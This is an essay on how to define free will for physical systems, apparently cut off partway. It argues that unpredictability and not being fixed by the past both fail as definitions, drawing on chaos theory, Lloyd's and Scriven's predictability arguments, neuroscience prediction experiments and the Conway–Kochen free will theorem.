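# Defining Free Will in Physical Systems: Why Unpredictability Is Not Enough and What a Definition Must Specify

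## What a definition of free will has to do

Free will is the traditional name for an important kind of control that people have, or seem to have, over what they do. Plato and Aristotle wrote about that control, and the Stoics and Epicureans later argued over whether it could exist in a world that runs by natural law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002, revised 2022) explains it as the power that makes a person's choices "up to" that person. People are physical systems, and if natural laws govern every atom in a person's brain, it is not obvious what remains for that person to control.

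Many people define free will by what is absent. Merriam-Webster lists two senses of the noun, "voluntary choice or decision" and the freedom to make choices "not determined by prior causes or by divine intervention". In a popular variant of the second sense, an act is free if nobody could have predicted it. The second sense and this variant are negative definitions, which specify what must be missing from the background of an act but not what the act or the agent must be like. A positive definition would specify the capacities or causal relations that a system needs to act freely.

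There is good reason to want a more precise definition of free will than the dictionary offers. In *Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, the philosopher Peter van Inwagen (2025) imagines a newspaper reader, Sally, who sees a headline saying that psychologists claim an experiment shows free will is an illusion. Sally thinks she understands the headline, and she doesn't take it to mean that everybody acts under threat. Van Inwagen denies that the words mean much to her. He argues that in everyday speech only the phrase "of one's own free will" has a definite meaning, which is that nobody coerced the person. The broader use resembles talk of "energy" in acupuncture, where a learned word lost its content as it passed into common speech.

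Van Inwagen thinks philosophers have done no better. In the 1960s their teachers introduced "free" as an abbreviation: someone did a thing freely if they did it and could have done otherwise. Later writers mistook the abbreviation for a theory and tried to correct it. Galen Strawson required that a free agent be ultimately responsible for what they do, and Robert Kane required both ultimate responsibility and the ability to do otherwise. Van Inwagen concludes that there is no longer a single concept to get right or wrong, and he advises people to state their theses without the phrase "free will".

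That conclusion seems too strong. People who cannot define free will still agree about a fair number of cases, and we can check a definition against those cases. The advice is still sound. A precise substitute for "free will" is a set of conditions that an editor could print in Sally's headline in place of the phrase, so that the headline makes a claim the psychologists could be right or wrong about.

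### Determined, random, uncertain, predictable

Negative definitions use a few terms that sound interchangeable but aren't. Van Inwagen (1983) defines determinism as the thesis that there is at any instant "exactly one physically possible future". *Reframing the Free Will Debate* (Potter, Ellis and Mitchell, 2025) also quotes a longer version, in which a complete statement of the facts at a time *t*, together with a complete statement of the laws of nature, entails every truth about what happens after *t*. This means that any two possible worlds with the same laws and the same past also have the same future.

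Van Inwagen now separates two claims that he admits he sometimes conflated. A world is deterministic if it is the only world with its past and its laws. A set of laws is deterministic if every world with those laws is deterministic. Suppose the laws allow more than one outcome only when two particles of some rare kind collide, and a world with those laws contains no such particles and no way of making them. That world has a single possible future even though its laws are not deterministic.

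Whether our world is deterministic is a question for physics. Potter and colleagues argue that the world is not deterministic because, according to quantum mechanics, particles do not have an exact position and an exact momentum at the same time, so there is no complete and exact present state for the laws to work on. Defenders of the de Broglie–Bohm theory, a version of quantum mechanics with deterministic laws, reject this argument. A definition of free will does not depend on the answer, as long as it can be applied whether or not the world is deterministic.

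An event is random, in the technical sense, when the past and the laws leave its outcome open but fix a definite probability for each possibility. Radioactive decay is the standard example. An atom with a half-life *T* has a probability of 1 − 2^(−*t*/*T*) of decaying within a time *t*, which is one half after one half-life and three quarters after two. A random event in this sense need not be pointless or disorderly, and the statistics of a large sample are extremely regular.

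Knightian uncertainty, a term from economics, describes situations in which several outcomes are possible but no probability distribution over them is available. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2013) uses the idea to define a stronger kind of unpredictability than that of a radioactive atom or the weather. Weather is chaotic, but forecasters can give well-calibrated probabilities for it, so it rains on about 70 percent of the days when they forecast a 70 percent chance of rain. Those probabilities may reflect the forecasters' ignorance of a deterministic process, whereas on the usual reading of quantum mechanics the atom's probabilities are a feature of nature.

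"Predictable" is the hardest of these words to define. A claim that an act is predictable is incomplete without saying who is predicting, from what information, with how much computing power and how far ahead. Aaronson deals with this by considering the best predictions that the laws of physics would allow anyone to make without destroying the system. This still leaves open whether the predictor may first replace each neuron in a brain with an equivalent microchip, and who decides whether the chip is equivalent.

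Determinism relates the past and the laws of nature to the future, and could hold in a world where nobody knew anything, whereas predictability also depends on who is predicting. Laplace's demon makes the two easy to confuse. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined it in 1814 as an intelligence that knows every force and position at one moment and calculates everything else. For the demon alone, whatever is determined is also predictable.

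### Compatibilists, libertarians and sceptics

Compatibilists hold that a person could act freely in a deterministic world, whether or not ours is one. The Stoic Chrysippus defended an early form of the view, on which an action is up to you when it comes about through you, from your own choice among the options as you see them, and not because something outside compels you. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, modern compatibilists think that irresistible urges, coercion and brainwashing reduce or destroy freedom, but that causation in itself does not. On one influential account, an action is free if the mechanism behind it can recognize reasons and adjust behaviour to them, which a deterministic mechanism might do very reliably. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 59.16 percent of the 1,758 philosophers who answered the question on free will accepted compatibilism or leaned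 towards it, according to PhilPapers' *Free will*.

Libertarians about free will believe that free will and determinism exclude each other, that we have free will, and therefore that determinism is false. Van Inwagen (2009), in *Metaphysics*, compares choices to forks in a road and says that to have free will is to be at least sometimes able to take more than one fork. His example is Jane, who is deciding whether to tell all or continue a life of deception. If determinism holds, the past and the laws of nature allow only one of these choices, and the libertarian concludes that Jane was never able to make the other. Some libertarians, like the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, also hold that the person must cause the choice, not the person's desires or any other mental state. In the survey, 18.83 percent accepted or leaned towards libertarianism.

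Free-will sceptics hold that nobody has free will. Hard determinists think this follows from determinism. Others, such as Derk Pereboom, think human beings lack free will whether or not determinism is true. As *Mind, Matter, and Freedom in Quantum Mechanics and the de Broglie-Bohm Theory* (2025) presents the argument, we have no more control over probabilistic laws than over deterministic ones. Galen Strawson thinks free will is impossible for any being. Sceptics can grant that people deliberate, form plans and carry them out, but they deny that this amounts to the control that the tradition had in mind. Their share in the survey was 11.21 percent.

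Another 2.5 percent of respondents judged the question too unclear to answer. Few philosophers seem to share van Inwagen's despair about the phrase, although the 1,758 respondents may have interpreted the question in different ways. The split also makes it harder to draft a definition. If it includes the word "undetermined", compatibilism is false by stipulation, and a compatibilist will reasonably reject the definition. Campbell, Mickelson and White (2023), in *A Companion to Free Will*, observe that a working definition that strikes one philosopher as neutral often strikes another as question-begging.

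### Six systems to try a definition on

The implications of a definition of free will are easier to see in simple systems, whose workings we can inspect, than in common examples such as murderers and brain scans. Four of the six systems below come from *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025) by Christian List, a philosopher at LMU Munich.

- A switch sits beside a radioactive sample and closes if a detector registers a decay within one minute. Otherwise it stays open.
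- A chaotic pendulum has a second arm hinged to the end of the first. Classical mechanics fixes its motion completely, but tiny differences in the starting angles grow so fast that forecasts soon fail.
- A thermostat turns the heating on when the room is colder than a set temperature, and off when it is warmer. One can describe it as "believing" that the room is cold and "choosing" to act.
- A chess program scores the legal moves in the current position and plays the one with the highest score. Given the same position it makes the same move.
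- A diner dislikes alcoholic drinks and orders an alcohol-free one at every restaurant. List is describing himself, and his friends, who know his tastes, can predict the order.
- A sleepwalker injures somebody. Judges treat this differently from a premeditated assault, and do not attribute the injury to the sleepwalker's free will.

Most people would call the diner's order free, but not the behavior of the switch, the pendulum, the thermostat or the sleepwalker. The chess program is a less clear case. List finds it counterintuitive to credit the program with free will, but the program does compare options and select one by a standard, as people do in some of their choices.

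The cases are meant to be compared with one another, so even a sceptic who believes that no one, including the diner, has ever acted freely can use them. The sceptic can still agree that if anything on the list is free, the diner is, and that a definition is wrong if it ranks the switch above the diner.

### Three tests

The most basic requirement for a definition is that something could satisfy it. No actual system has to, but there must be a coherent description of one that would. List mentions two conditions that make this difficult. One requires a free choice to override the laws of nature, and the other requires a free agent to control the whole causal history of the action, including everything that shaped the agent's character. Such conditions would rule out legal responsibility from the start, and a judge could not use them to tell a sleepwalker from an assailant.

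An impossibilist like Strawson might reply that this test is unfair. "The largest prime number" is a good definition even though nothing satisfies it, and Euclid's proof that nothing does was a discovery. Perhaps the impossibility of free will is a discovery of the same sort. The reply has force, and a definition that fails the test may still describe what people mean by free will. But it can't be used to tell free systems from unfree ones, so anyone who wants to do that needs another definition.

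A definition should also give the right answers in clear cases, but it is hard to decide which cases are clear. Experiments on ordinary judgement give some guidance. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that Eddy Nahmias and colleagues asked people to imagine a supercomputer that infallibly predicts every action. A strong majority still said that a person who robs a bank in that world does so freely and is to blame. Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe asked, in the abstract, whether anyone in a deterministic universe could be morally responsible, and 86 percent said no, the incompatibilist answer. But when they described a man in the same universe who burns down his house to kill his wife and children, 72 percent held him responsible.

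Researchers still disagree about which of these answers reflects people's real understanding. But people's verdicts on determinism change with the wording of the question, so none of them belongs among the clear cases. People distinguish a diner from a sleepwalker much more consistently. The supercomputer study is also modest evidence against defining a free act as one that nobody could predict.

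The remaining test is that someone with a full description of a system should be able to work out whether it meets the conditions. The description may include the system's parts, the laws they obey and what the system would do in altered circumstances. The conditions need not be measurable in a living brain, where the relevant facts may be out of reach for a long time. Aaronson splits free will into being free of external constraint and being "willed by you", and the second condition fails this test. He sets it aside as outside science, arguing that whatever the facts were, a doubter could insist that the real author of your decision was God, the universe or an impersonating demon, and no observation would count for or against the doubter. A definition that keeps the idea of "willed by you" must therefore restate it as something a description could settle, such as a causal relation between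 the system's goals and its behaviour.

### Whether the word should track moral responsibility

One might try to choose between definitions by asking what the concept is for, and a common answer is holding people responsible. Many philosophers now define free will as whatever control a person must have to deserve praise or blame. Campbell and colleagues trace the growth of this practice to the period after 1969, when Harry Frankfurt argued that responsibility does not require an ability to do otherwise. Philosophers could no longer define free will as that ability without taking sides in the dispute, and defining it in terms of responsibility let them keep discussing the same thing.

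List prefers to keep free will and responsibility separate. For him free will is a descriptive notion that helps to explain behaviour, while responsibility is a normative one. He thinks great apes plausibly have free will although they lack the moral understanding that responsibility requires. Van Inwagen has a different reason not to define free will as the control that responsibility requires. He argues that nobody is responsible for anything unless they were at some time able to act otherwise, and he means this as a substantive thesis that needs premises. Under that definition, "responsibility requires free will" would be trivially true, which would obscure the question he wants to argue about. The definition also relies on "moral responsibility", which is itself contested. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes answerability, attributability and accountability, each with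 its own conditions.

Nobody deserves praise or blame for ordering an alcohol-free drink, so a philosopher who ties free will to responsibility has to ask whether the diner exercises the kind of control that would make him blameworthy if something moral were at stake. The philosopher can answer only after saying what that control consists of. The phrase "whatever control responsibility requires" does not identify it, so on its own it fails the test of checkability. Philosophers have to describe the control whether or not they link free will to responsibility.

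## First attempt: free will as unpredictability

On the popular definition, an act is free if nobody could have predicted it. Someone who knows the thermostat's set temperature and can see a thermometer can predict every click, while a visitor who knows neither can only guess, so the same thermostat's freedom would depend on who is watching. Forecasts of the chaotic pendulum fail after a few swings, and how soon they fail depends on how precisely somebody measured the starting angles. A person with a pencil can't work out the chess program's move before the program plays it, but a faster computer running the same program can. The timing of a prediction also matters, because the diner's friend predicts little if she announces his order while he is already giving it to the waiter.

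The definition therefore has to specify a predictor, the information it has, the precision required and the deadline, as any claim about predictability must. An act is then free relative to a predictor if the predictor can't use that information to predict the act by the deadline to the required precision. People who talk about free will rarely want it to be relative to a predictor. To avoid this, they have to make a claim about all predictors, and then decide whether "all" means the ones that exist or any that could exist.

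### From practice to principle

In *The Free Will Function*, Sabine Hossenfelder (2012) starts from the minimal condition that an agent with free will can perform an action that nobody but the agent could predict. She defines an agent as any subsystem of the universe and an action as any change in the agent's state, so the condition does not apply only to people.

If "could predict" means "could in practice", she finds the condition too vague to use, because it doesn't specify who is predicting, by which methods, how precisely, or whether the forecast has to arrive before the action. She asks whether the planets had free will before Kepler wrote down his laws in the early seventeenth century, as the practical reading implies.

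If it means "could in principle", progress in astronomy no longer matters. Hossenfelder still thinks the condition is too weak. An agent might be unpredictable only because nobody can ever obtain complete information about it, even if there was only one thing it could do. We could never predict the motion of particles we cannot interact with, but that is no reason to think their motion is undetermined. She therefore strengthens the condition to require that a free agent be capable of at least one act that was not already inevitable, given everything that anyone could in principle have known beforehand.

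Any act that meets the tighter condition is unpredictable in principle, but the reverse does not hold. The tighter condition no longer refers to prediction, and it rules out free agents in any universe where each state fixes all the later ones, however little the inhabitants know. Hossenfelder realises that many compatibilists will prefer to stop at unpredictability in principle, and she gives two names for the kind of free will this would leave them with, Edward Fredkin's "pseudo free will" and David Albert's kinder "inviolable private will".

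She adds that a free action must not result from a fundamentally random process, since nobody thinks a block of radioactive material has free will. The two requirements seem to rule out every possibility, because every fundamental law physicists now use is deterministic, random or a mixture of the two. Her "free will function" is meant to show that a third kind of law is at least mathematically possible.

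Suppose that at certain moments the laws allow an agent ten ways to continue, labelled 0 to 9. Let τ be a transcendental number (a number that, like π, solves no polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients) that nobody knows. Let the agent's *i*-th choice be the decimal digit of τ at position *N* − *i*, where *N* is very large, so that the choices run through the digits backwards. The choices are not random, because the function gives one definite value for each. But not even a Laplacean demon that knows the present state of the whole universe could work out the next choice from the past, because the digits do not follow from that state. Hossenfelder describes such a world as "determined but not deterministic". She treats the function as something like a basic law of nature, which nothing else explains, and does not suggest that our world contains one.

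The example proves that "neither deterministic nor random" is a consistent description, but it is much less convincing as an account of free will, because the digits have nothing to do with the agent's reasons. If an engineer could connect such a function to a switch, so that odd digits closed it and even digits opened it, the switch would meet all of Hossenfelder's conditions. If such a function controlled the diner, he would order whisky whenever the digit for whisky came up. Hossenfelder suggests that we might loosely think of the function as the agent's character, but it would produce the same digit whatever was on the menu.

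Her argument implies that the most precise version of the popular definition concerns what the past fixes and no longer involves prediction. Anyone who wants to define free will by prediction has to use one of the looser versions, which have other problems.

### Determined but unpredictable

Hossenfelder remarks that calling a deterministic process "chaotic" does not make it any less deterministic. The simplest way to see this is a rule that turns one number between 0 and 1 into another:

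*x* → 4*x*(1 − *x*)

Starting from 0.3, the rule gives 0.84, then 0.5376, then 0.99434496. No step involves chance, so anyone who starts from the same number gets the same sequence.

Suppose a forecaster has measured the starting number with an error of 10^−15. If we write *x* as sin²*θ*, the rule turns it into 4 sin²*θ* cos²*θ*, which equals sin²(2*θ*). Each step therefore doubles the angle and any error in it, so the error in *x* roughly doubles too. Since 2^10 is about a thousand, the error grows about a thousandfold every ten steps, to 10^−12 after ten steps, 10^−9 after twenty and 10^−3 after forty. After fifty steps it is about as large as the whole range from 0 to 1, so the forecast is useless.

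Better measurement extends the forecast only a little. Three more correct decimals in the starting value add ten steps, so forecasting step 1,000 would require about 300 correct decimals. Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, points out that measurement errors generally grow exponentially in chaotic systems, and that in many other systems they grow more slowly but still eventually ruin the forecast.

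If free will meant unpredictability in practice, this sequence would be unfree for the first forty steps and free from about the fiftieth, and a better measuring instrument would move the boundary. Yet the starting number determines every later one. According to *Against free will in the contemporary natural sciences* (2016), Laplace had this kind of determinism in mind. The paper treats his demon as a figure of speech and notes that he denied finite beings its powers of prediction.

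### Deciders that cannot foresee their decisions

The forecaster in the last example lacked information. Seth Lloyd, a physicist and engineer at MIT, argues that even a forecaster with all the relevant information could not predict some decisions. In *A Turing test for free will*, Lloyd (2013) assumes that every decider is a physical system that a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory, could simulate. A decider receives the description of a problem and answers yes or no, or never finishes.

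Suppose a program F could correctly predict what any decider will do with any problem. We could then use F to build another decider, G. Given a decider's description, G runs F to predict what that decider answers when it receives its own description, and then gives the opposite answer. If F predicts that the decider will never answer, G answers yes. When G receives its own description, it therefore answers no if F predicts yes, and answers yes if F predicts no or predicts that G will never answer. F is wrong in every case, so no such program can exist. This is a version of Alan Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop.

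Real decisions have deadlines, so Lloyd also considers deciders limited to *T* steps and counts a failure to answer in that time as a no. A general method can now forecast any such decider's answer by running it for *T* steps. But the method must sometimes take more than *T* steps. If it always finished in time, G could use it, answer within the limit and contradict it as before. Lloyd concludes that a decider generally can't find out what it will decide in fewer steps than it takes to decide, and he thinks this is why people feel free even if their brains are deterministic.

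The theorem rules out a prediction method that works for every decider, but a particular decision may still be easy to foresee. Lloyd gives the example of his lunches with his wife at Josie's in Santa Fe, where for years he studied the menu for a long time and then always ordered chile rellenos. Until he chose, he felt that anything was possible, but his wife knew all along what he would order. His choice therefore fails Hossenfelder's minimal condition, that nobody except the agent could predict the action.

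Aaronson objects that arguments of this kind don't rule out one person, Alice, predicting another, Bob. Alice needs only slightly more computing power than Bob. For instance, one program can simulate, in about *n*^2.0001 steps, any program that takes *n*² steps on an input of length *n*. If Bob's free will consisted in computing faster than anyone trying to predict him, whether he had it would depend on how powerful Alice's computer was.

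Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, doubt that the speed of a simulation matters to free will at all. They imagine a cook, John Smith, who sometimes makes an omelette with maple syrup in memory of his Canadian wife. Scientists scan his flat overnight and simulate him on a computer locked in a safe. If the simulation finishes before breakfast, they can show John the forecast. If it finishes after breakfast, they can open the safe and show him that last night's data had already fixed the omelette. Whether John has free will should not depend on when the simulation finishes. Krumm and Müller ask instead whether a simulation could get the answer right without containing some counterpart of John's thoughts about his wife. They conjecture that for most processes it could not, but they have not proved it.

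Lloyd also proposes a test, which a decider takes by itself:

1. Am I a decider, something that takes in the inputs for a decision, processes them and issues the result?
2. Do I decide by recursive reasoning, a process that a computer could in principle simulate?
3. Can I model and simulate, at least in part, my own behaviour and that of other deciders?
4. Can I predict my own decisions beforehand?

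A decider passes if it answers yes to the first three questions and no to the fourth. By the theorem, four yeses cannot all be true. A thermostat is a decider, but it fails because it has only two internal states and cannot model anything. A chess program would presumably fail on the third question too, since it can only calculate chess positions. According to Lloyd, a phone's operating system passes, as long as one can add memory when it runs short. It can simulate other computers, and it has to keep track of its own use of memory and processor time. Its programmers haven't set it up to answer personal questions, but they could.

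Lloyd says that a decider who passes the test will tend to believe that it has free will, but he does not offer the test as proof that the belief is true. A trivial machine could be built to answer yes, yes, yes, no to any four questions. Lloyd replies that we needn't believe it and that a cheat harms only itself. The test also classifies deciders, not their acts. The sleepwalker would pass it the next morning, but that result would not help a judge assess the injury.

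### The box that does the opposite

Lloyd's proof depends on a decider that contradicts its forecast, and such a decider is easy to build. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with a red light and a green light. Someone enters a forecast of which light will come on, and the box turns on the other one. Newtonian mechanics allows such a box, and a very short deterministic program could do the same.

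Suppose the box is in a deterministic universe, with a forecaster who knows the laws and the complete state of that universe, can calculate as fast as she likes, and must enter her forecast into the box. The facts she knows determine which light will come on, yet any forecast she enters will be wrong. The philosopher Michael Scriven introduced this paradox of predictability in 1965, in a paper on what he called an essential unpredictability in human behaviour. Karl Popper had made a similar point earlier.

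Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, express the paradox in algebra. Let *P* be the announced forecast and *A* the act, each either 0 or 1. A correct forecast requires *P* = *A*, but the device ensures that *A* = not-*P*, so a correct forecast would need *P* = not-*P*, which has no solution. More knowledge doesn't make a correct announcement possible. Suppose the forecaster always announces 0 when her calculations give no stable answer. She can then work out that she will announce 0 and that the device will do 1. She can write "1" in her private notebook and be right, but if she announced 1, the device would do 0.

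Rummens and Cuypers conclude that determinism guarantees predictability only for an observer outside the universe, whose forecasts have no effects inside it. Ismael adds that nobody inside could know enough to forecast everything, because the local facts a forecaster collects, however many, never rule out something else arriving and interfering. Dorst thinks this reply fails, and takes the paradox to support the view that laws of nature summarise what happens rather than make it happen.

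Whoever is right about the laws, the box meets a fairly strong version of the definition, because no forecaster who must announce her forecast to it can succeed, however much information or computing power she has. Yet nobody calls the box free. Rummens and Cuypers make the same point about "soulless" machines and conclude that unpredictability is not sufficient for freedom.

Ismael reads the paradox more hopefully. In the book chapter *The Paradox of Predictability*, Ismael suggests that our ability to act against anything people tell us we will do is a concrete, practical sense in which we are free, even under deterministic laws. Syrakos (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, denies that the paradox supports compatibilism in this way. The box has this ability too, and little else, which is a problem for Ismael's suggestion. But the box can only defy a forecast, while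 a person who hears one can defy it or go along with it. Rummens and Cuypers conjecture that people have this "take-it-or-leave-it control" even in a deterministic universe. If that difference matters, the person is free because of how she responds to a forecast, and it doesn't much matter whether the forecast turns out wrong.

### Predictable and free

Unpredictability doesn't seem necessary for free will either. Rummens and Cuypers imagine someone who is predicted to help a neighbour fix his shed tomorrow and sees no good reason not to. They find it implausible that a prediction undermines someone's freedom just because it fits that person's personality and reasons. List makes the same argument about ordering alcohol-free drinks. His friends understand his reasons and can predict his order, but he still faces a choice each time. If free acts had to be unpredictable, he would order freely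 among strangers but not among these friends.

Aaronson, in *PHYS771 Lecture 18*, thinks unpredictability is not sufficient for free will but "somehow necessary". He argues that if we could predict a box's output without looking inside, we would probably agree that the box has no free will. If, after he made a choice, someone showed him a card on which they had already written it, he would take that as evidence that he had no free will either. His later account of freedom relies on Knightian unpredictability. Hossenfelder reports that at a 2011 conference on the foundations of physics, 17 of 40 respondents thought a perfect predictor of their choices was possible, and 18 of 38 said such a predictor would undermine free will.

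I suspect the disagreement is partly about how the predictor makes the forecast. List's friends reason from what he likes, and would change their forecast if he came to like wine. Their success is some evidence that his preferences control his orders. A predictor who used the position of the planets, and kept getting the order right whatever List wanted, would be much more alarming. We can't tell from the card in Aaronson's example which kind of predictor wrote it. A perfect forecast of every choice might still threaten free will, but the diner's order alone is enough to refute the definition.

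### Prediction experiments

Researchers have tried to forecast simple choices, and journalists often cite their results as evidence against free will. The best-known experiment is *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (2008), in which Soon, Brass and colleagues scanned volunteers with fMRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity. The volunteers watched a stream of letters that changed every half second and pressed a button with either the left or the right index finger whenever they felt the urge. They then reported which letter had been on the screen when they decided. On average they pressed 21.6 seconds into the trial, and they reported making 88.6 percent of their decisions in the last second before the movement.

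The researchers trained a program to tell left choices from right ones using local patterns in the scans. Patterns in the frontopolar cortex, at the front of the brain, carried information about the choice seven seconds before the volunteers reported deciding. Because the blood signal lags behind neural activity, the team estimated the real lead at up to ten seconds. A region of the parietal cortex also carried early information about the choice. Bode, He and colleagues later repeated the experiment with a more powerful scanner in *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI* (2011).

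The accuracy was only about 60 percent, where guessing gives 50. Critics such as Lages, Boyle and Jaworska (2013), in *Flipping a coin in your head without monitoring outcomes?*, suspected that the program might be exploiting the order of the choices, because people are bad at producing random sequences. Members of the original team then reanalysed the button presses without any brain data in *Sequential dependencies between trials in free choice tasks* (Allefeld, Soon and colleagues, 2013). They used a simple rule that predicted whichever choice had most often followed the previous one. It was right 64 percent of the time, mainly because the twelve volunteers switched buttons more often than they repeated them. The team had also selected volunteers who chose left and right about equally often in a pilot test, so the balance in their choices is weak evidence about people in general.

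The scanner may still have detected more than habit. Allefeld and colleagues warn against comparing the two percentages directly, because the brain-based figure came from signals pooled over each run of choices, not from single trials. And if the scans had contained only a leftover trace of the last choice, the program should have identified the last choice better than the next one. Soon, Allefeld and colleagues tested this in *Predictive brain signals best predict upcoming and not previous choices* (2014) and found usable information about the next choice but none about the last. The early signal therefore seems to be real, though weak. A later experiment gives some reason for caution about how early it appears. Jeay Bizot (2023) recorded preparatory brain activity a second or more before spontaneous button presses, but could not predict which option people would choose until very close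 to the movement.

For two equally likely options, a forecast with 60 percent accuracy removes only about 0.03 bits of the one bit of uncertainty. That accuracy is also compatible with different accounts of what happens in the brain. The early activity might settle the choice in a fifth of the trials and have no influence on the others, where guesses would be right half the time. It might tilt every choice slightly. Or it might settle every choice but be poorly measured by the scanner. In *Neuroscientists Should Set a High Bar for Evidence against Free Will*, an essay in Scientific American, Aaron Schurger, Adina Roskies and Uri Maoz argue that such a result may reflect only a tendency towards one option, not a decision, and that anything short of nearly perfect accuracy may be equivocal. They also object that the experiments study meaningless choices, which people make for no reason.

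Highly accurate prediction would not settle the matter either. Schurger and his co-authors point out that we can predict you will brush your teeth tonight, and that this does not take away your free will. Medical Xpress (2008) quotes the team of John-Dylan Haynes, who led the 2008 study, as saying that they did not yet know where the brain makes the final decision, or whether a person can still reverse a decision that these areas have prepared.

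Aaronson predicted people's choices more accurately than the scanner without using brain data, although on a different task. For a class at Berkeley, he wrote a small program that asked people to type "f" or "d" repeatedly and guessed each key in advance. It was right between 70 and 80 percent of the time, because people alternate too often and fall into other patterns. Aaronson couldn't beat it even though he knew exactly how it worked. One student held it to exactly 50 percent and, when asked for his secret, said that he "just used his free will".

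If a free act is just an unpredictable one, he would have been the only person in the class who typed freely. But his score shows only that this program found no pattern in his typing. The radioactive switch would have scored the same. So would somebody who repeatedly applied the rule *x* → 4*x*(1 − *x*) to a typical starting number, typing "f" when the result was below one half and "d" otherwise, even though the rule and the starting number would have fixed every key in advance.

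## Second attempt: free will as not being fixed by the past

Even a fixed sequence of keys can defeat a forecaster, so an obvious change is to leave forecasters out of the definition and require that the past not fix the act. Physicists use a condition of this kind, which they have stated precisely in two versions, because what some experiments show depends on whether the experimenters choose their measurements freely.

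In the first version, a choice is free if it is not a function of the past, meaning that the same past can lead to different choices. Conway and Kochen use this version in *The Free Will Theorem* (2006).

The second version is statistical. Colbeck and Renner (2013), in *A short note on the concept of free choice*, call a choice free if it is correlated only with things in its causal future. Suppose a physicist prepares a system in state *Z*, chooses a measurement *A* and records the outcome *X*. If *A* is free, knowing *Z* does not help anyone guess *A*, so *P*(*A*|*Z*) = *P*(*A*). The choice may still be correlated with *X*, because the outcome should depend on what the physicist measures.

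Neither version implies the other. A choice that follows the past 99 times in 100 is not a function of the past, but it is strongly correlated with it. A switch welded into one position is uncorrelated with everything because its position never varies, so it counts as free in the statistical sense, even though its position is trivially a function of the past.

### The free will theorem

Conway and Kochen used the first version to prove a result about particles. It concerns particles of a type called "spin 1". An experimenter can choose any direction in space and measure the squared component of such a particle's spin in that direction, and the answer is always 0 or 1. The proof needs three assumptions:

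- SPIN: if the experimenter measures three mutually perpendicular directions, two of the answers are 1 and the other is 0.
- TWIN: physicists can prepare two particles that always give the same answer when measured in the same direction, however far apart they are.
- FIN: there is an upper limit to the speed at which information can travel.

SPIN and TWIN are predictions of quantum mechanics, and FIN comes from relativity. Critics asked what counts as "information" in FIN, so *The Strong Free Will Theorem* (Conway and Kochen, 2008) replaced it with a weaker assumption called MIN. Suppose one experimenter is on Earth and the other on Mars, and they measure so close together in time that no light signal could pass between them. Under MIN, each can freely choose any direction on a fixed list, and neither particle's answer depends on the choice made on the other planet. The answers are assumed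 to be independent of the distant choice because, by relativity, observers in different states of motion disagree about which measurement came first. For some of them, the choice on Mars comes after the answer on Earth, and a later choice can't affect an earlier answer.

Kochen and Ernst Specker proved in 1967 that it is impossible to write 0 or 1 beside every direction so that each perpendicular triple contains exactly one 0. A particle therefore cannot already have an answer for every direction that the measurement reads off. Their proof used 117 directions, and Asher Peres later found one with 33, the symmetry axes of three cubes, each made by turning the same cube 45 degrees about a different one of its axes. If one direction has a 0, every direction perpendicular to it must have a 1. Those 1s force 0s elsewhere, and after a few more steps two perpendicular directions both need a 0, which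 the rule forbids. Where the rule leaves a choice, the symmetry of the cubes makes the options equivalent.

A determinist can avoid this by supposing that the result in a direction depends on which other two directions the experimenter measures with it. The second particle rules this out. The experimenter on Earth measures one of 40 triples (*x*, *y*, *z*), while the one on Mars measures a single direction *w* from the 33.

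1. Suppose the past and the settings together fix both particles' answers.
2. By MIN, the answer on Mars does not depend on the triple measured on Earth. If we hold all earlier events fixed, it depends on *w* alone. Call it *θ*(*w*).
3. For the same reason, the three answers on Earth depend only on *x*, *y* and *z*.
4. By TWIN, the answer on Earth for *x* must equal the answer on Mars if *w* is *x*, and likewise for *y* and *z*. The answers on Earth are therefore *θ*(*x*), *θ*(*y*) and *θ*(*z*).
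5. By SPIN, exactly one of these is 0, for each of the 40 triples. But then *θ* would be an assignment of the kind that Kochen and Specker proved impossible.

So the supposition in step 1 is false, and the past does not fix the answers. Step 2 relies on the experimenters' freedom. It holds the past fixed and runs the settings through all 40 × 33 = 1,320 combinations, which makes sense only if any of them could have followed the same past. If the past had allowed only one, *θ* would need values only for that one, and there would be no contradiction. The theorem therefore shows that if the experimenters' settings are not a function of the past, neither are the particles' answers. Conway and Kochen conclude that particles "must have their own share of this valuable commodity", meaning free will.

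### Electrons with free will

Conway and Kochen add that a similar proof works for triplets of spin-1/2 particles, which they call "just as much free agents" as spin-1 particles. Electrons are spin-1/2 particles, so if free will means not being fixed by the past, electrons have it whenever physicists do.

On the usual reading of quantum mechanics, the radioactive switch also meets this definition of free will. The chaotic pendulum does not, and neither do the thermostat and the chess program as we ordinarily describe them. The diner meets it if something undetermined in his brain could have changed his order, and fails if not. The same is true of the sleepwalker, so the definition cannot separate the two. If brains turned out to work deterministically, the switch would meet the definition and the diner would not.

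Conway and Kochen expected the objection that this isn't free will, and say their wording is deliberately provocative. They define free will as the opposite of determinism, and think it natural to suppose that the particles' freedom is the ultimate explanation of our own. They believe that most of the particles' free decisions cancel out on a large scale but that the brain prevents some of the cancellation, though they describe no mechanism. They also admit that they can't prove the experimenters are free. Everything could be fixed in advance, like the second showing of a film, but they find it hard to take science seriously in such a universe.

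They dismiss compatibilism as a product of the days when all known physics was deterministic. But compatibilism does not depend on whether our world is deterministic, so neither this objection nor the theorem bears on it.

### How much the theorem adds

Goldstein, Tausk and colleagues (2009), in *What Does the Free Will Theorem Actually Prove?*, argue that the free will theorem is not new for deterministic theories and is wrong for theories that involve chance. Their first point relies on the physicist John Bell's 1964 proof that no "local" theory can reproduce all the predictions of quantum mechanics. In a local theory, the setting at one detector does not affect the odds at the other, and once we know the particles' full state, learning one result tells us nothing more about the other. A deterministic theory meets the second requirement because the full state and the settings already make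 both results certain. MIN supplies the first. A deterministic theory that satisfies MIN is therefore local, and Bell had already ruled it out.

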